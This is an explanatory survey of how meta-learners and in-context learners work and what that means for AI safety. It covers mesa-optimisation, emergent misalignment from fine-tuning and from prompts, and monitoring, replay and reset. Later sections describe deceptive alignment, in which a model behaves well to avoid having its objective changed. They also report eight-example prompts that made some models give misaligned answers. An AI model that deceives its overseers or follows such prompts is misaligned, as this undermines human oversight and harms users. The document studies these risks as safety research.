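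Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement, and they compare this to theories of gradient descent inside transformers. But falling energy does not show that anything in the network minimises it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rival explanation to Arditi (2026), who found induction heads in the same model and argued that it succeeds because these heads accumulate the transitions in the prompt, in which case it would not need a map of the whole graph.

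Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy rose along a different curve from a perfect copier's. With 50 equally likely words, a copier that needs to see a word only once would know the current word 64% of the time after 50 draws and 87% after 100. They also ruled out a copier that needs to see each word twice. These comparisons do not rule out real induction heads, which may become reliable more gradually.

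Simple copying could even produce the map. Suppose a long walk goes around a ring of ten words whose activations are unrelated at first, and a previous-token head adds to each word's activation the average of its two neighbours' activations. This multiplies a pattern that repeats $k$ times around the ring by $1 + \cos(2\pi k/10)$. The pattern with one cycle grows by a factor of 1.81, while the one that alternates from word to word disappears. The single-cycle pattern's share of the variation between words rises from 22% to about 60%, so a plot of the two strongest dimensions would show a ring even though the network had only mixed each word with the one before it.

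Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations by mixing stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring. When the graphs shared the same 16 words and supplied equal amounts of text, the activations contained both layouts, in separate dimensions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend. However, one of their measures, a normalised version of the energy that should fall as the match improves, rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens.

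Kowalyshyn and colleagues also copied the final token's activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours. From about layer 26, the model also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. The researchers take this as evidence for more than copying, but a grid walk of 1,400 tokens would almost certainly have shown all 24 of the grid's links, so an induction head could have copied the next word from the grid prompt before they moved the activations.

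Their steering experiment is more convincing. They calculated the average difference between grid and ring activations in one set of prompts, multiplied it by five and added it to the activations in other ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the preference for grid neighbours, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. An average over many prompts is unlikely to contain the answer to a particular one, so the model probably does represent which graph is present. Steering worked much less well for links that the prompt had not shown, which suggests that the model also relies on copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate in parallel.

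### Learning or conditioning?

In 2020, people debated online whether an agent that adapts to its task is running a learning algorithm of its own or only conditioning on its observations, as any policy with memory does. The debate began with a post by Scholl about an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick's group had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks. After the researchers fixed the weights, the networks still improved at each new task. They also responded faster to new rewards when the odds kept changing, as people do. Botvinick described this as a second learning algorithm that emerged from the first.

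Scholl took the result as tentative evidence that mesa-optimisation might be common. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced this term for cases where a learned model is itself an optimiser, for example because it searches possible actions for one that scores well on some objective.

Rohin Shah replied that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts what Botvinick's group found. The tasks were mostly bandit problems, where a good policy has to try the options, remember the rewards and choose accordingly, so successful training will produce a policy that adapts. Shah accepted both descriptions, "conditioning on observations" and "a learning algorithm", but thought the result should not have changed readers' beliefs much. He also argued that good behaviour in the training environment cannot show whether the weights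 encode a search, because the network might have memorised what to do.

Scholl answered that the researchers had been surprised even though they knew the field well, and that a group at OpenAI had described a similar system in similar terms. Scholl also found it hard to see how an agent could reliably find its way out of unfamiliar mazes without some kind of search. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not evidence about internal structure. Another participant distinguished between recognising a task seen in training and learning a new one.

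In their broadest forms, the two descriptions lead to the same predictions, because both mean that the output depends on the history through a state. No experiment can decide between them until someone defines them more narrowly. A weather forecaster who knows that rain tends to follow rain will predict better after seeing one rainy day, and few people would call that a new learning algorithm. If the pattern of rain differs from place to place and the forecaster has to infer it, "learning" sounds more natural, but the equations have the same form.

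Several narrower claims do lead to different predictions. One commenter suggested that the agent might follow a simple rule, such as usually choosing the option that paid best in the last ten steps. Suppose one option has paid 80 times in 100 tries and another 50 times in 100, but each paid 5 times in its last ten. An agent that uses only recent rewards will treat them alike, while one that keeps full counts will estimate their chances at about 0.79 and 0.50. Researchers can tell recognition from learning by testing the agent on tasks from outside training, as in the two-coin example.

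Establishing whether an agent plans is harder. For example, a left button might usually lead to room 1 and a right button to room 2. If the agent presses left, unexpectedly ends up in room 2 and finds a reward there, an agent that repeats rewarded actions will press left again, while one that uses a model of the building will press right. Scholl cited an experiment that compared learning with and without such a model, and its results favoured learning with one. But an outer loop with thousands of similar episodes could also have taught the network to switch buttons in this situation without planning. If the buttons' usual destinations were never reversed in training, reversing them in a test would help to distinguish planning from a learned habit. Inspecting or editing the network's state would provide further evidence.

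### Inferences that fail

An interpreter cannot infer how a network learns in context from how ordinary networks learn, as Panwar and colleagues showed with transformers that favored high-frequency waves. To predict what a network will get wrong after a few examples, the interpreter needs to know which tasks the outer loop trained it on, or at least test the inner loop directly.

An explanation of one checkpoint may also fail for the next. Tigges and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the general mechanisms were consistent but the neurons implementing them changed considerably. A claim that a model uses induction may therefore hold for longer than a claim about which neurons or heads implement it. But the general claim can also become outdated. According to Biderman and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025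 that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

Two systems can produce the same outputs using different algorithms. For episodes of up to 20 coin flips, the counting rule needs only 231 states, one for each possible pair of counts. A table with a separate entry for each of the 2,097,151 possible sequences could store the same predictions. No test within those 20 flips could distinguish the two by their outputs, but the table would have no entry for a sequence of 21 flips. Real networks are unlikely to contain complete tables like this, but they may combine a general rule with memorised cases, and tests that resemble the training data will not show which of these produces a given prediction.

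Finally, a network may not use information that a researcher can decode from it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the response, and inert if it does not. They repeated Park and colleagues' experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2, and found similar maps. When they placed the walk at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens, the models often failed. The models' activations mapped the graph about equally well in both cases.

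In a second test, the prompt contained a walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models applied the rule correctly to a new word about 40% of the time on a 4 × 4 grid, and most larger grids and longer rules were harder. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so inferring the rule was not the main difficulty. The map was also less accurate in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk, which suggests it had partly faded by the time the model needed it. Leading closed models that reason in writing before answering had some success but were also unreliable.

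## Do the differences matter for safety?

Four independent arguments link how meta-learners learn to AI safety. They concern the errors of systems that have not finished learning, the possibility that training produces a system with its own goals, bad behaviour that a model picks up from its prompt, and the limits of monitoring. The evidence is much better for some of these arguments than for others.

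### Errors of a system that has not finished learning

Rabinowitz argued that we can use the order of learning to predict which errors a system will make before it has finished learning. For example, suppose a network sets the doses of two drugs. The first dose should rise by 3 mg for each standard deviation of body weight above the average, and the second by 1 mg for each standard deviation of kidney function above the average. Weight and kidney function are unrelated, so the task has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1.

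Partway through training, an ordinary deep linear network might have learned the first rule completely and the second not at all. A meta-learner that learns both at the same pace would reach the same average squared error after learning about 68% of each.

| Patient | Correct change | Strong rule only | 68% of both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 standard deviations above average | First drug: +6 mg | +6 mg | +4.1 mg |
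| Kidney function 2 standard deviations below average | Second drug: −2 mg | 0 mg | −1.4 mg |

The ordinary network gets the dose exactly right for heavy patients but doesn't adjust for kidney disease. The meta-learner adjusts both doses in the right direction, but not by enough. Neither is safer in general. The meta-learner is the better choice if a slight overdose of the second drug is dangerous, and the ordinary network is better if the dose of the first drug has to be exact.

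The two systems also need different checks. A tester who knows the strengths of the modes can predict that the ordinary network will be missing the kidney rule. For the meta-learner, the 68% figure is only an average over many episodes, and what the meta-learner fails to learn in any one episode depends on the examples. If every patient in the prompt has average kidney function, even an ideal learner will learn nothing about the second rule. Testing the meta-learner therefore requires looking at the examples as well as the task.

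An early, simple solution may be worse than incomplete. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider the case where it is also misaligned, meaning that it does something other than what its designers want. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks, in which a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

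$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

Here $\ell$ is the solution's average loss per example and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the misaligned one, but its $\lambda$ is 5 higher. The learner will then prefer the misaligned solution, despite its higher loss, until it has seen about 4,200 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour solutions similar to those a Bayesian learner favours, so training could favour a misaligned solution for a while. This is a hypothesis, since the formula describes Bayesian learners. For the same reason, the formula applies at least as directly to meta-learners, such as the transformers that Deora and colleagues studied, which favoured the simpler of two rules that fitted their prompt.

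It is hard to say which deployed systems would learn everything at the same pace. Rabinowitz's LSTMs did so because their training tasks favoured no mode or frequency. TabPFN, which people use on real tables, seems biased toward low-frequency functions, and LLaMA-2's estimates resembled bell curves before they approached other distributions.

Strong evidence shows that two small networks with equal losses can make quite different errors, and that the order of learning explains why. But nobody can yet predict which part of a task a deployed language model will have missed after three examples, so a user can only test the parts that matter most.

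### Could an in-context learner have goals of its own?

Bad behaviour might also come from a learned goal, if the network is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a network that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented within it, the mesa-objective. They call gradient descent, which trained the network, the base optimiser, and the loss it reduces the base objective.

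The two objectives may agree in training and differ afterwards. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent whose objective is to reach red things would skilfully navigate to the objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why training on many tasks might favour mesa-optimisers. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ tasks that need different solutions. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a system that contributes $x$ bits of its own to whatever task it meets. Each task then receives

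$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose a base optimiser needs 20 bits of optimisation power to build a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, that applies one bit to every task. With ten tasks, using the 20 bits directly is better, because each task gets two. With 1,000 tasks, each would get only 0.02 bits, so building the mesa-optimiser is far more efficient. A meta-learner's outer loop contains a great many tasks, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered research on meta-learning the closest anyone had come to producing mesa-optimisers.

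The model shows why a network might do more of the computation at run time, but that computation need not be a search. The counting rule for coins adapts to any bias without comparing candidates or containing an objective. Hubinger and colleagues also say that a learned algorithm need not have a mesa-objective. They compare such a system to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, not because it optimises anything.

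A transformer that performs gradient descent in its activations comes closer to the definition, with its error on the prompt's examples as the criterion. But even if we call this a mesa-objective, it concerns only how well a model fits some data. It does not favor one prompt over another, or favor influencing what happens next. Pretraining would not reward such influence either, because the next word of a training text is the same whatever the network predicts.

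Later papers often use the terms more loosely. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) says that in-context learning constructs an internal mesa-objective during a single pass through the network. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) keeps the idea of search but says that mesa-optimisers can appear whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, describes mesa-optimisation as likely in capable systems and links it to in-context learning. A broad definition is acceptable, but it makes it easy to treat a network that fits straight lines as evidence that some networks pursue goals.

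One reason to still take the possibility seriously is that good behaviour in training does not rule it out. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger describes a maze whose exit always has a green arrow beside it in training. An agent that seeks exits and one that seeks arrows behave identically until someone moves the arrow. Hubinger argues that we therefore need to know what kind of internal algorithm training tends to produce.

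Training a network to predict text may encourage it to search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimisers, so predicting them may require a process similar to their own reasoning. For instance, a network might continue a chess player's commentary better if it can look for good moves. Many language models also go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this stage, their outputs affect their later inputs, and training can reward planning.

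Defining the danger as internal search may also be too narrow. *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition covers systems that search through options but excludes systems, such as thermostats, that steer towards an outcome as they go. A network could cause harm by steering competently towards the wrong outcome without comparing plans.

On the other side, Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to favour ready-made rules over search. They also set demanding conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser behaves well in training only to avoid having its objective changed. Such a system would need an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some knowledge of how training selects it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A coin predictor's estimate disappears at the end of each episode and meets none of these conditions.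 A goal encoded in the weights could persist, but learning in context is not evidence that a network has one.

The evidence for this argument is the weakest of the four. It consists mainly of definitions and simple models, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise, general test for whether a network is an optimiser. Researchers have shown that networks adapt at run time, which also causes the dispute about learning and conditioning, but that finding hardly changes how likely the networks are to have goals.

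### Bad behaviour from fine-tuning and from prompts

A prompt can make a model behave badly whether or not the model has goals. Researchers have compared prompts with fine-tuning most closely in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

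Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using about 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained each model on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and counted only the difference between the two versions. On their main test, misalignment in GPT-4o rose by 13 percentage points. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters.

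The misalignment appeared late in training in seven runs, including one run each of three other models. On average, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment rose by a statistically significant amount. A smaller rise may have begun earlier, but stopping at that checkpoint still avoided most of the misalignment and lost little of the coding ability. This order is the opposite of the one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe. Stopping early helps if broad misalignment is learned last, but it could lock in a misaligned solution that is learned first.

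Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, with no change to the weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rates in that study were 2% to 17% for examples of bad medical and security advice, and zero for examples of insecure code.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave newer models prompts with eight examples of reckless financial or sporting advice, followed by one of 64 other questions. About 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses were misaligned when the advice appeared as sample questions and responses for the model to continue, compared with less than 1% when it appeared as reference documents. The results were similar on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. In a separate test, where the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier turns in a conversation,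 the rate stayed below 5% unless the user also asked the model to continue in the same way, which raised it by about 45 percentage points.

| | Fine-tuning (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Prompt (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | About 5,400 | 8 |
| Models with a clear effect | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 |
| Models without one | Most of the smaller open models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 |
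| Timing | Late, after most of the task | Strongest with two to eight examples |
| What reduced it | Stopping earlier or a lower learning rate | A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence |

The effect in Grok 4.1 was smaller, at 11 percentage points for financial advice. In each of four tests on Gemini, the system message, a separate instruction from the developer, reduced the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero out of 105 responses. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to get around this instruction.

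The difference between sample responses and documents makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of assistant it should be. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is reckless, and a reckless assistant is three times as likely as a careful one to give each bad answer. After eight bad answers, that probability rises to 98.5%. A document written by someone else is weak evidence about the assistant, so it should barely change the estimate.

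Two findings do not fit this account, however. The assistant's own earlier turns should reveal at least as much as sample responses, yet they had little effect without a request to continue. More examples should also strengthen the effect, but in Gemini longer prompts weakened it, as the model refused more often. Research that Liu and colleagues review shows that long prompts can also weaken trained refusals, so prompt length has no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that their experiments show when the effect occurs but not what mechanism produces it.

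The evidence does not establish that fine-tuning learns the narrow task first and the broad misalignment last, while in-context learning does the reverse. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of bad behaviour, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how well Gemini imitated the narrow advice at each prompt length. It would be fairer to give one model the same examples in a prompt and through fine-tuning, then measure both the narrow and the broad effect at every stage.

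Other evidence does suggest that changing the weights and changing the prompt have different effects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data set. When they used a prompt to give a model a bad character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference.

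The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, since Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer where the relationship was strongest. They also told the model to adopt a character, which differs from giving it examples of bad advice. Still, the result gives testers of fine-tuned models a reason to concentrate on prompts that resemble the new training data, even if the subject is different. Changing the format of the data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half, although the content stayed the same.

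Misalignment rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that they depend on the data set, the model, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and the resulting bad answers may look like misalignment. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding incoherent answers and checking a sample by hand. The human raters found slightly more misalignment than the automatic judge did.

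There is good evidence that a short prompt can cause broad misalignment in some of the leading models of 2026, and equally good evidence that others resist the same prompt. A developer cannot assume that a model that withstood harmful fine-tuning will also resist such a prompt, or vice versa.

### Monitoring, replay and reset

Developers can monitor training by following the loss, testing checkpoints and screening the data. None of this reveals what the inner loop will learn from prompts that nobody has written yet. This limit follows from what a meta-learner is, but experiments are needed to find out how much it matters.

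*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposing side. New arguments may justify a change of opinion, but someone who evaluated these models only at the start of a conversation would have recorded different opinions from the ones users met later.

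In other ways, in-context learning is easier to oversee than fine-tuning. The material the model learns from is in the prompt, where people or other programs can read it. Frozen weights also keep the update rule $g$ the same, so in principle anyone who has the weights, the starting state, the inputs and any random choices made along the way can exactly reproduce every state and output of an episode.

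This difference could be very useful after an accident. Suppose an agent reads 40 documents and then deletes the wrong files. An investigator could return to the moment before the deletion, remove one document at a time, and see when the agent stops making the mistake. With an ordinary learner, finding which training example caused an error may require training the network again.

Replay is harder in practice. Computers that run calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny differences can occasionally change a word in the output. Outside investigators also depend on the company that runs the model. Liu and colleagues note that the name of a closed model does not refer to a fixed version, so they recorded the date and raw output of every run.

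Inner-loop learning is easier to undo than fine-tuning. Clearing the context removes everything the inner loop has learned, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires an earlier copy of the weights. But the same prompt would have the same effect again, and any harmful tendency in the weights would remain. Clearing the context also cannot recall an email the agent has sent or erase a file it may read in its next session.

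Persistent memory weakens these safeguards. If an assistant saves notes and reads them in later conversations, a new conversation no longer starts from a known state. An investigator needs the notes as they were at the time, along with the record of the conversation. A reset also has to clear the notes or restore an older version. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described networks that keep a state between episodes as completely hypothetical. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* now cites improvements in memory as one reason text builds up in a model's context without deliberate action by the user.

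Hubinger and colleagues also thought that memory would make mesa-optimisation more likely, because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to search. A deceptively aligned system could build on its earlier reasoning faster than training corrected it. It might also infer from an unusually long memory that training had ended. These possibilities are speculative, but evaluators can address part of the problem by testing a model with the kinds of memory it will have after months of use, as well as with an empty one.

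People can at least read notes. If a model instead updates its weights during use, as in test-time training, $g$ itself changes, and useful lessons become mixed with harmful ones in the same numbers. Investigators would need to save the weights regularly or record every update. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes, while a 100,000-word transcript takes up less than one megabyte. Updating only a small set of added weights would reduce the storage needed, but people still couldn't read the lessons.

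Continued training gives developers another chance to correct mistakes. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger accepts this but argues that it changes less than it seems to, because a model has to respond to each new input before anyone can give feedback on the response. Its safety therefore still depends on how well its earlier training generalises, and later correction can't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

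The case for replay and reset as safeguards rests mainly on how these systems work, because published tests of either are hard to find. Researchers could test replay by planting a harmful document in a long record of an agent's work and measuring how often investigators can identify it by replaying the episode. They could run the test first on an agent that starts with an empty memory, then on one with saved notes, and finally on one whose weights changed during the episode.
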